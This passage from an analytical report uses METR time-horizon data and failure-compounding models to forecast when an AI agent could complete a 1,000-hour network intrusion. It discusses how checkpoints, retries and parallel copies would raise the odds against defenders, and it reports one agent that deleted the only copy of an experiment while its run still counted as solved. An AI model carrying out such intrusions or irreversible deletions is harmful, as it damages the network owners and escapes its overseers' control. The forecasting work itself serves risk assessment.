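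### Who divides the work

Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance for his agents on what to pursue, how to measure progress and what infrastructure to use, though he could reuse much of it on other projects. The agents still set poor priorities and tended to treat the work as finished before trying any serious improvement, so he had to remind them what mattered and push them to continue. He expected that 15 minutes of advice from a person every day or so would help them a lot.

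Over a six-month operation, 15 minutes a day comes to about 45 hours. That is roughly a third of the 130 hours assumed earlier for the leader of the intrusion, but longer than the 27-hour horizon of the best public models. The work could be divided, however. Greenblatt says that many of the agents' mistakes are obvious even to someone who knows little about the state of the project, so a different adviser could step in each day.

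Spotting an obvious mistake is easier than choosing the right way to divide the work. Greenblatt observes that some software is hard to build piece by piece because its designers must understand the complex whole before deciding how to structure it. Ngo, too, classes supervising large projects as a one-month task, much longer than most of the work being supervised.

In the intrusion, the planner would have to decide what each of the hundred tasks should pass on to the next before knowing what the earlier ones would find. If the planner can divide the work in a few hours and revise the plan from short notes, the planning may fit within current horizons along with everything else. But if revising the plan well requires someone who has followed the operation from the start, planning is the longest indivisible part, and cutting the other work into smaller pieces will not shorten it.

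## The case that neither count gives a usable number

Both counts assume that the hours a human would need for a step are a fair guide to how hard it would be for an AI. They differ only in which hours they compare with the horizon. Several critics reject the shared assumption. If they are right, it makes little difference whether a forecaster treats the six-month intrusion as one 1,000-hour task or a hundred ten-hour tasks.

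Some of their objections are more serious than others. If human time is off by some factor as a measure of difficulty, a forecaster can widen the range of estimates and still make the comparison. But the comparison fails if longer work isn't reliably harder for AI, or if the work has no definite length.

### Hours as a unit of difficulty

Adam Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, doubts that hours can measure the difficulty of very different tasks on one scale. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. Scholl asks in what sense Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand takes enormous physical effort, persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine takes skill with people, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism takes scientific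 insight.

One reader replied that a measure could fail for people and still work for AI, because different things limit them. Working memory limits human thinking, but it might hardly matter among aliens who all had vast amounts of it. Another reader compared the horizon trend to scaling laws, the regular improvement in a language model's predictions as developers use more data and computing power. Nobody has derived from first principles why better predictions should bring useful skills, yet they do. Scholl broadly agreed, but thought that scaling laws had stronger evidence behind them and that even scaling laws may imply little about dates.

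The comparison with scaling laws is a good but partial answer. Hours only have to track difficulty to be useful to a forecaster, and Fithian found that they do so well across METR's software tasks as a whole. But this doesn't justify adding up hours of different kinds of work. The intrusion's 100 hours of reconnaissance may be hard in a different way from the 200 hours spent on its final objective. An AI could have a long horizon for one and a short horizon for the other, so no single horizon would be right to compare with the total. This is a bigger problem for the single-task count, because the chain count allows a separate horizon for each stage.

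### Tasks with a known answer

Scholl also argues that METR's tasks differ in kind from taking over the world, and likens forecasting from them to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. Each METR task has precise instructions and a program that checks the result. To write such a program, somebody must already know what a solution looks like, and often how to recognise partial progress. Scholl expects such problems to be easier than average. AI companies can also train models directly on the checks, so models may be unusually good at tasks that are easy to test.

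Thomas Kwa concedes part of this in METR's January note. He writes that companies can turn anything a computer can grade into training material. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which is hard. According to METR's results page, agents' performance drops substantially when METR scores their work as a whole instead of with automatic checks. Newsroom America reports that in the November tests, models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

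Figures from AI companies give some idea of the gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article about OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The 46% success rate suggests a horizon of roughly three hours for the research tasks, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success, where horizons based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the METR horizons indirectly, from the models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks.

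Part of the gap may exist because METR times people who are new to the material. If the companies' task lengths are based on their own staff's time, the same work would look much shorter inside OpenAI than in METR's suite.

Measured horizons can also understate what agents can do. Cotra points out that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game. Each would take a person weeks or months, and the results, though imperfect, were better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. These tasks were very well specified, as one would expect from Scholl's argument.

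An intrusion is only partly checkable. An intruder can check whether it has access to a machine, but may be unable to check whether anyone has noticed. Scholl's objection is therefore weak for some stages and strong for others. If the gap between checkable and uncheckable work stays about the same size over time, the objection implies a wider margin of error. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continued, no fixed correction would work.

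### Differences between kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers nine existing benchmarks. For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no area where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

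The gaps can be even larger outside these benchmarks. Kwa's note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Epoch AI notes that a similar analysis would have given the chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, though they could do almost nothing else.

A forecaster can allow for a gap of known size. A hundredfold gap takes between six and seven doublings to close, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. At Tesla's rate, closing the same gap would take 11 years, so an error in the growth rate can matter much more than an error in the starting point.

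On some benchmarks, though, task length hardly affects scores. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on questions about videos of under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video takes few extra steps. It considers a time horizon meaningless on a benchmark if, for most models, doubling task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

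Much office work would fail that test. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from across the US labour market. Each doubling of a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.08, so making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate only from 60% to about 53%. In roughly half of the job families, length had no statistically detectable effect.

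A curve this flat makes the horizon depend almost entirely on the standard of success. Rearranging the curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted gives very different horizons for the same models:

| Standard the answer must meet without edits | Average success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 100 hours |
| As good as an average worker's | 50% | 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 0.2 seconds |

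The last figure lies far outside the data and has no practical meaning. The growth of such a horizon is also misleading. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's data, yet success on 90-minute tasks rose only from about 60% to about 70% between spring 2024 and summer 2025.

These results come from written answers, not agents working on long projects. They don't overturn METR's finding for software and cybersecurity tasks, where success falls much more steeply as tasks get longer. So the comparison can still hold for the technical stages of an intrusion. But for a scenario step that consists mostly of persuading people or managing an organisation, there may be no meaningful horizon to compare it with.

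### Seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem

Human time is a problematic measure for very long tasks because METR's method counts only the people who succeed. For Fermat's Last Theorem, it would count only Andrew Wiles, who took about seven years. A commenter on METR's results objected that this doesn't mean people, or even mathematicians, can prove the theorem in seven years. Many highly skilled people had tried and failed. If an AI failed to settle a comparably hard conjecture, it would be odd to conclude that it couldn't do what people can do in seven years.

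Successful times can be misleading. Suppose 100 experts work on each of two problems for up to ten years. Each expert has about a 10% chance per year of solving the first problem and about a 1% chance per year of solving the second. Around 63 experts solve the first and ten solve the second. METR's method, which takes the geometric mean of the successful times, would make the first a 2.8-year task and the second a 3.6-year task. An expert is only a tenth as likely to solve the second problem in any given year, but its measured length is only about a quarter longer, because the lengths mostly reflect how long the experts kept trying.

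The estimate of 1,000 hours for the intrusion has the same weakness if it describes only intrusions that worked. Suppose defenders catch nine out of ten skilled people who try. An AI that succeeded half the time would then succeed five times as often as skilled people do, so a forecaster who waited for a 50% horizon of 1,000 hours would be waiting for far better than human performance. For work that people have attempted many times, forecasters could largely fix this by asking how often skilled people succeed as well as how long they take. This can't help with Jurkovic's work-year of labour, because nobody has carried out a catastrophe of the kind he describes, so there is no successful attempt to time.

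### Work that comes in bundles

Epoch AI's point that everyday tasks come bundled with their context is a bigger problem for the chain count. An AI answering an email about a possible job must know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free, and one following up on a conversation must know what people said. An employer can easily give the AI access to a calendar, but supplying the rest might require routinely recording in-person conversations, which raises privacy and security problems.

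Epoch AI also describes an extreme version of the chain count, which it calls absurd. In this version, any job can in principle be split into one-second tasks, so an AI that could do every one-second task should be able to do all the work in the economy. Epoch AI objects that the pieces depend heavily on context and that, when the whole job goes wrong, it is hard to tell which piece caused the failure.

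The same problem arises with less extreme pieces. The intrusion's 1,000 hours could be split into a hundred ten-hour tasks or 20,000 three-minute tasks. Fithian puts the horizon of GPT-4, a model from 2023, at four minutes. By this reasoning, GPT-4 was already capable of a six-month intrusion, which is plainly false. A forecaster who can choose the length of the pieces can make almost any model look capable.

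The chain count therefore shows nothing until someone has established, independently of any model's horizon, that the work can be divided into tasks of the chosen length. Greenblatt's software projects provide some evidence that easily tested programs can be divided this way, but nobody has provided evidence that an intrusion can be divided into ten-hour tasks.

### What a three-year horizon would mean

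The single-task count keeps the work whole, so bundling is less of a problem, but the count needs horizons much longer than any METR has measured. Kwa warns that speculation about horizons of months or years is fraught. One reason is that it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon would have a manager's help. Another is that METR has not precisely defined the range of work its tasks are supposed to represent, so reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could produce quite different trends. Fithian sees no reason in advance why difficulty should keep rising with length beyond 30 hours as it does below that, and it could level off or rise much more steeply.

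A forecaster could settle the question about managers by requiring 1,000 hours of work without one, but METR has no tasks long enough to measure that. For now, this objection rules out any precise threshold of 1,000 or 2,000 hours, though it doesn't affect horizons of about a day.

Another criticism is less damaging than it looks, because a forecast that counts doublings of the time horizon only requires them to keep arriving at a predictable rate. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that time horizons can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If every extra hour represented the same gain in ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. An intrusion 83 times as long as a model's horizon therefore doesn't require a model 83 times as capable, but the forecast doesn't assume that it does.

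### Why forecasters keep using it

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Forecasters' need for a unit doesn't make this one accurate, but the alternatives are no easier to use. For example, Epoch AI's index of general capability gives scores to models but not to an intrusion, while a security professional can at least guess how many hours an intrusion would take.

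The better defence is that the trend has held. Kwa still stands by the long-run growth rate and the extrapolation to one-month tasks, but attaches little importance to any particular model's horizon. One of Scholl's readers reached a similar view after weighing METR's results across several kinds of work. They found modest support for exponential growth in many areas, but almost no information about when AI would acquire skills such as taking over the world.

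Estimates of the time horizon vary widely with the kind of work. Greenblatt put the horizon for easily checked software at about 20 times METR's, and Naam's figures for OpenAI put the horizon for real research work at about one thirty-third of METR's. Applying these ratios to the best public models' 27-hour horizon, and ignoring the different success rates behind them, gives a range from about 50 minutes to 540 hours. A ten-hour piece of the intrusion falls well inside that range, so its length alone can't show whether today's models could do it. The full intrusion, at 1,000 hours, is above the range, but less than twice its upper end. Testing agents on whole simulated operations may be more informative.

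## How failures multiply across steps, and what checkpoints change

A chain of short tasks succeeds only if every task does, so it can be hard to complete even when each task lies well within an agent's time horizon. If n tasks each succeed independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability p^n. At 90% per task, a chain of 50 succeeds about 0.5% of the time. To have an even chance of completing the chain, the agent would need a 98.6% success rate on each task.

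When an agent already gets nearly every step right, a small gain in accuracy lets it complete many more steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the rule for compounding success rates to give the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s. That number is ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the chance of getting each step right. An agent that gets 99% of steps right drops below an even chance of success at step 69, while one that gets 99.9% right goes about ten times as far.

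### Why splitting alone gains nothing

The same rule can describe a single long task. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted a simpler curve than METR's to METR's original results. He assumed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human time, if it has not failed yet, never changes. Success then falls with task length as a radioactive sample decays:

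S(T) = 2^(−T/h)

An agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon, is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a human would need. Doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of completing one day's work has a one-in-four chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

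Under this model, how a forecaster divides the work doesn't change the odds of completing it. An agent completes one 40-hour task with probability 2^(−40/h), and 25 of them in a row with probability 2^(−1,000/h), the same as for a single 1,000-hour task. It needs a half-life of 1,000 hours for an even chance. Dividing the intrusion into ten-hour pieces, each shorter than the 27-hour horizon of the best public models, therefore doesn't make the whole more likely to succeed. With a 27-hour half-life, an agent would complete one such piece 77% of the time, but a hundred in a row only about once in 140 billion attempts.

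On METR's own curve, with β = 1, the same agent would complete a single 1,000-hour task 2.6% of the time, nearly four billion times as often as under Ord's model. Ord found that the two curves fit METR's data about equally well, though he compared them by eye and did not claim that the hazard rate is exactly constant. There is evidence that the rate changes as a task goes on. We can therefore infer little about an agent's chances at 1,000 hours from data on tasks of up to a day or so. The two counts are also equivalent under Ord's model but not on METR's curve, where completing all of a hundred independent ten-hour tasks would be far harder than completing one 1,000-hour task.

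### Catching failures and trying again

Splitting helps once there are checkpoints. Suppose a check after each task catches a failure with probability c, never rejects good work, and lets the agent repeat the task from a saved state as often as necessary. Each attempt then has one of three outcomes. The agent succeeds with probability p. It fails and the check catches the failure with probability (1 − p)c, in which case it tries again. Otherwise it makes a silent error, which the check misses and which ruins the rest of the chain. Adding up the chances of succeeding at the first attempt, the second, the third and so on gives the chance that the task eventually succeeds:

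p / (1 − (1 − p)c)

At p = 0.9, the odds of success on each task are 9 to 1. A check that catches 90% of failures, with a retry after each one caught, leaves a tenth of them and raises the odds to 90 to 1. A check that catches 99% raises them to 900 to 1. The chain of 50 tasks then succeeds about 58% of the time with the first check and 95% with the second, compared with 0.5% without checks. Most of the gain comes from the first few retries. With the 90% check, allowing one retry per task raises the chain's success rate to 38%, and allowing two raises it to 55%.

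The length of the pieces now matters as well. This table applies the formula to the 1,000-hour intrusion, for an agent with a 27-hour half-life and no defenders:

| Length of each task | No checks | Checks catch 90% of failures | Checks catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 40 hours | Almost 0% | 2% | 64% |
| 10 hours | Almost 0% | 6% | 75% |
| 1 hour | Almost 0% | 7% | 77% |

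Cutting the tasks to less than ten hours reduces the risk only a little, because by then almost all the remaining risk comes from silent errors. For very short tasks, catching 90% of failures helps as much as making the half-life ten times as long, and catching 99% helps as much as making it a hundred times as long. The table assumes that an hour's work is as easy to check as a week's, which is doubtful if nobody can judge a piece until later work depends on it.

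By the same formula, GPT-4 would have had an even chance of completing the intrusion as 20,000 three-minute tasks only if checks had missed no more than about one in 20,000 of its failures.

### How many failures real checks catch

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that repeating a task until the result passes cannot make up for a poor check, because wrong results can still pass. This hurts weak agents most, because they produce more wrong results for each right one. If a check catches 90% of failures and passes every correct result, an accepted result is right 99% of the time when the agent succeeds at 90% of attempts, but only 53% of the time when it succeeds at 10%. In programming tests, Stroebl and colleagues found that some weak models could not match a strong model's single attempt even with unlimited retries. When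 accepting a wrong answer carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Real checks also reject correct results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a more general formula that allows for this, and the checkpoint formula above is the special case in which no correct result is rejected. If the 90% check also rejected half of all correct results, the 50-task chain would succeed 33% of the time instead of 58%, because each needless retry could introduce an error that the check misses.

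How often agents notice problems gives a rough idea of c. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into the tools used by six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek's R1. When the tool returned an error message, the agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so only 58.8% of the time, and telling them to check every result made no difference. Using these figures for c, the 50-task chain succeeds about 62% of the time if every failure produces an error message, but only 11% if every failure looks plausible. The 11% figure may be too high, since the agents also reported problems in 26.8% of runs without an introduced fault, though some of those problems were real. Stronger models may do better, but agents may find their own mistakes harder to spot than a faulty tool's.

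Estimates of how much checkpoints help can also count the same check twice. Agents in METR's tests could already test and correct their work before submitting it, so p includes the benefit of any failures they caught. The remaining failures are ones they missed or could not fix. If the same agent reviewed the same evidence again, it would probably catch few of them, so a useful checkpoint has to add new information.

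Such information often comes from the environment. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 agent runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. Software agents overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed what the agents had missed. Agents operating a computer through a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, since they had less feedback for finding and confirming a fix. A forecaster therefore can't treat c as a fixed property of a model, because the same agent may have a high c in the stages of the intrusion where a mistake produces an error message and a low c elsewhere.

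An agent that notices a failure may also need to return to a point before things went wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. According to the annotations, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop. Nobody tested these judgements by rerunning the agents, but they suggest that a checkpoint after each ten-hour task would do little to fix a bad division of the intrusion into tasks.

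### When failures are not independent

If each task in a chain of 50 succeeds 90% of the time, the chain's success rate depends on how the failures are distributed across attempts. If the failures are independent, the chain succeeds 0.5% of the time. If they all fall in the same tenth of attempts, it succeeds 90% of the time. If every attempt contains exactly five failures, in different places each time, it never succeeds.

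In practice, chains of jobs have succeeded more often than they would if each job failed independently. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on chains of up to 20 connected jobs, which they carry out by sending requests to simulated online services. Models completed 93% of the jobs when each stood alone. Wan and colleagues multiplied the success rates of the separate jobs and predicted that 41% of 20-job chains would succeed, but 74% did. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which does not require every intermediate job to be done in full. Wan and colleagues think the rest is because a model that copes with the early jobs in a simulated world tends to cope with the later ones too.

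Failures also cluster within a run. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, steps were wrong 3 to 5% of the time after a correct step and 40 to 58% of the time after a wrong one. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs with no errors, but it also makes recovery harder for an agent that continues from a damaged state instead of returning to a clean one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

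Retries are not independent either. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, solves an average problem in one mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten attempts at a problem would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The measured rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks show a similar split.

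A single task that the agent can never do is enough to stop a chain. If 2% of possible tasks are beyond the agent, a chain of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Retries can't raise the success rate above 36%, even with perfect checks. For the hundred tasks of the intrusion, the limit is 13%. The agent could do better only by changing its plan to avoid the impossible task.

### When a failed attempt can end the operation

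Retries are free in the formula, but defenders can make them expensive. Suppose each caught failure also ends the operation with probability q, for example because it alerts somebody. The agent then gets to try again only if it catches the failure and the operation survives, which has probability c(1 − q). Each task eventually succeeds with probability:

p / (1 − (1 − p)c(1 − q))

If each task has a 90% chance of success (p = 0.9), the agent catches 90% of its failures (c = 0.9), and only half of failures can be retried (q = 0.5), the 50-task chain succeeds about 5% of the time, down from 58% when every failure can be retried. Catching every failure would raise this only to 7%, because half of the failures would still end the operation. Reducing how often tasks fail would help more.

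For the intrusion, the formula can be turned round to find the half-life that an agent would need for an even chance of completing all hundred ten-hour tasks:

| Share of failures caught | No caught failure ends the operation | One in ten does | Half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 90% | 103 hours | 193 hours | 552 hours |
| 99% | 13 hours | 112 hours | 507 hours |

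The single-task count gives the top row. The chain count gives ten hours, close to the 13 hours at the bottom left. In this model, choosing between the counts means estimating c and q. A 27-hour horizon is long enough in only one case, where checks catch 99% of failures and no caught failure ends the operation. If one caught failure in ten ends the operation, the agent needs a half-life about four times as long as 27 hours, no matter how many of its failures it catches.

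Operations can also end this way without an opponent. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in all, three-quarters of them irreversible.

Repeating an action can also do damage if the first attempt worked but the confirmation was lost. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply tried again in this situation duplicated the action's effect 53% of the time. That might mean paying a bill twice on an ordinary website, or giving defenders a second chance to notice an intrusion.

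The formula leaves out the risk that defenders may notice the agent's work even when it succeeds. If each of the hundred tasks carried a 1% chance of such exposure, the operation would stay hidden to the end only 37% of the time. Checkpoints can't reduce this risk, and extra attempts would add to it.

### Parallel attempts

An AI system that can run many copies of itself does not have to rely on a single operation. If each of a hundred copies attacked a different network and had a 5% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed, provided their failures were independent. One success may be enough if any network with enough computing power will do. But if the AI needs one particular network, the copies all face the same defenders, and one exposed attempt may end them all. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots, so they may all fail for the same reason.

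Wan and colleagues gave 19 models five attempts at every task. The share of tasks that a model completed at least once ranged only from 85% to 92%, while the share it completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The models look almost equally capable if one success in five attempts is enough, but an agent working on a live system may not get another try.

Parallel attempts can also serve as a check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so a single run would almost certainly have failed within the first several thousand moves. MAKER split the puzzle into single moves and had the model generate each move repeatedly until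 one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If errors are independent and the agent is right more than half the time, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With 90% accuracy per task, the same voting rule would raise the success rate of a 50-task chain from 0.5% to 93%, using about four attempts per task.

Voting is much harder to apply to an intrusion. MAKER's prompts contained the strategy for the puzzle, each move had one correct answer, so the system could compare answers exactly, and it voted before making each move. Two good reports from ten hours of reconnaissance would not match word for word. Copies of an AI could vote on a plan before anyone acted on it, but they could not each carry out the same stage on a live network and then discard all but one of the results.

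### Errors that nobody can undo

Some failures will always be unrecoverable, because the check either misses them or catches them too late. If each task has a fixed chance of such a failure, however small, the chance of completing the chain falls towards zero as the chain grows. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.9, the chance of completing the chain drops below one half at 7 tasks with no checks, at 63 if checks catch 90% of failures, and at 625 if they catch 99%.

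Unrecoverable errors are a problem for Kokotajlo's argument that horizons could pass every finite length within a few years. An agent with every relevant skill could still make one, and a longer task gives it more chances to. If the rate of these errors halved every four months, the horizon would double every four months, which is ordinary exponential growth. The horizon would become infinite only if the rate reached zero.

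The argument doesn't limit how long a finite horizon can be, though, and a forecaster concerned with a 1,000-hour intrusion doesn't need an infinite one. It also assumes that the agent takes the same precautions however long the task is, but MAKER's designers could keep the overall chance of success constant by requiring a few more votes for a longer puzzle. People make unrecoverable errors too, yet companies complete projects that take millions of working hours, partly by arranging the work so that few mistakes can ruin the whole project on their own.

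Many errors also take time to become unrecoverable. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. At each step, a run with no outstanding error has a 3% chance of introducing one, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming permanent. If the agent never corrects its errors, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without permanent failure. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an outstanding error at each step, about 60% of runs do. The rates are invented, but they show that an agent can survive many mistakes if it corrects them soon enough.

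## Whether agents fail more or less often as a task goes on

In the half-life model, an agent that hasn't yet failed is as likely to fail in the last hour of a task as in the first, so its chances of success don't depend on how a forecaster divides the work. If the hazard rate changes during the task, the division does affect those chances, even without checkpoints. An agent that fails mostly at the start, perhaps because it misreads the instructions, should keep going once it has started well. If an agent instead gets worse with time, perhaps because its own mistakes mislead it, it would do better to hand over to a fresh copy every few hours.

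A Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study survival, can describe either pattern. It adds one number, the shape k, to the half-life model:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

S(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task of length t, and h is its 50% horizon. With a shape of 1, the hazard rate is constant. With a shape below 1 it falls, as the risk of death does after infancy, and with a shape above 1 it rises, as it does in old age. An agent with a 20-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a 20-hour task whatever the shape, but the shape determines whether it gains by splitting the task into two ten-hour halves:

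| Shape | Chance of surviving the first ten hours | Chance of surviving the next ten in the same run | Chance of completing both halves with a fresh start between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling hazard) | 63% | 79% | 40% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| 2 (rising hazard) | 84% | 59% | 71% |

The last column assumes that the fresh copy can take over without loss and that the second half is no harder for it than the first.

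### Why hazard rates seemed to fall

In February 2026, nine months after proposing the half-life model, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard rate probably isn't constant. He was convinced by Gus Hamilton's Weibull fits to METR's data, which gave every model a shape parameter significantly below 1, meaning that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

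If these shapes are right, an agent does better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. On tasks ten times as long as its horizon, an agent with a shape of 0.6 succeeds 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% at a constant hazard rate. A person with the same horizon and a shape of 0.37 would succeed 20% of the time. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, the agent succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 93% at a constant hazard rate and 74% for the person. An agent with a shape of 0.6 and the best public models' 27-hour horizon would complete the 1,000-hour intrusion as a single task about 0.2% of the time. That is far above the half-life model's figure but about a tenth of the 2.6% on METR's curve.

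Ord notes that newer models have lower hazard rates at every point in a task, but that the rates still fall in much the same way as the task goes on. He had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, because its 50% horizon was unusually long for its performance at 80% reliability. He was puzzled that its estimated hazard rate fell much as it did for other AI agents, and he suspected that the data for any single model were too noisy.

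### Differences between tasks can look like a falling hazard

METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks, rather than following one task as it gets longer. This can make the hazard rate appear to fall when it does not.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and one hour on the rest. Its hazard rate is constant within each task. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 62% of two-hour tasks and 55% of three-hour tasks. The agent tends to fail early on tasks that don't suit it, so the longer a run has lasted, the more likely it is that the task suits the agent. A forecaster who took these figures for the progress of a single task would wrongly conclude that the agent had a 25% chance of failing in the first hour, 17% in the second if it got that far, and 11% in the third.

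*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem is general. Any curve of METR's form with β no greater than 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate could even rise during every task, and no curve of METR's or Hamilton's form could rule that out, however precisely it was measured. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates but different difficulties, a Weibull fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for leading models.

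Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI agents. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task of about two hours, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of those tasks. In METR's tests, GPT-5's runs did so on about two-thirds. Nguyen and Fithian report that across METR's whole data set, repeated runs all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only task length and the AI system mattered. An agent's failures therefore cluster on particular tasks, as one would expect if differences between tasks cause much of the falling hazard in Hamilton's analysis.

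Reading METR's data as the progress of a single task can also be misleading. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, which on that reading would mean that an agent that got through the first two minutes would rarely fail until minute 30 and would then start failing again. A simpler explanation is that METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be hardly more difficult for AI than its two-minute tasks.

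### Running the same task twice

METR runs each agent several times on every task, so its data contain more information than the curve does. Two one-hour runs of the same task expose an agent to the first hour's risk twice, while one two-hour run exposes it to the first hour's risk and then the second's. If the two hours are equally risky, the agent is as likely to succeed in both short runs as in the long one. If the second hour is riskier, the agent is more likely to succeed in both short runs than in the long one.

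Zhao turns this comparison into a test. Let P₁(t) be the average chance that an agent completes a task of length t, and P₂(t) the average chance that it completes the same task in both of two runs. Then:

P₂(t) = P₁(2^(1/k) × t)

In this formula, k describes how the hazard rate changes during a single task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a task twice as to complete one twice as long. The agent with two kinds of task passes this test, since it completes both runs of a one-hour task 62% of the time, the same as its success rate on two-hour tasks. A multiplier below 2 indicates a rising hazard rate, and one above 2 indicates a falling rate.

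The multiplier for GPT-5 was about 1.2 in METR's older data release, which has 170 tasks, and 1.4 in the newer one, which has 228. The multiplier for Claude Opus 4.6, which is only in the newer release, was about 1.45, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.9. No model in Zhao's main analyses had an interval entirely above 2, so those analyses provide no evidence of a falling hazard rate, though they don't rule one out.

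Zhao also found some evidence of a rising rate. In the older release, the intervals for all five leading models were entirely below 2, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer release, nine of ten leading models had such intervals when Zhao used all runs. With only runs started at different times, three of the five models that allowed this comparison did. With only tasks whose lengths came from timing people, none of the ten did. The releases have 155 tasks in common, so the newer results do not independently confirm the older ones.

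Zhao cites a related result by Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Under Zhao's formula, it would be four times shorter if the hazard rate were constant.

All this depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. Once task difficulty is accounted for, the runs must be independent. If runs tend to succeed or fail together for some other reason, the hazard rate will seem to rise even when it doesn't, and Zhao's check for this would often miss it. The mix of difficulties must also be the same at every task length, and the average success rates must follow a curve of METR's form. Finally, a ten-hour task must be as risky as the first ten hours of a longer one.

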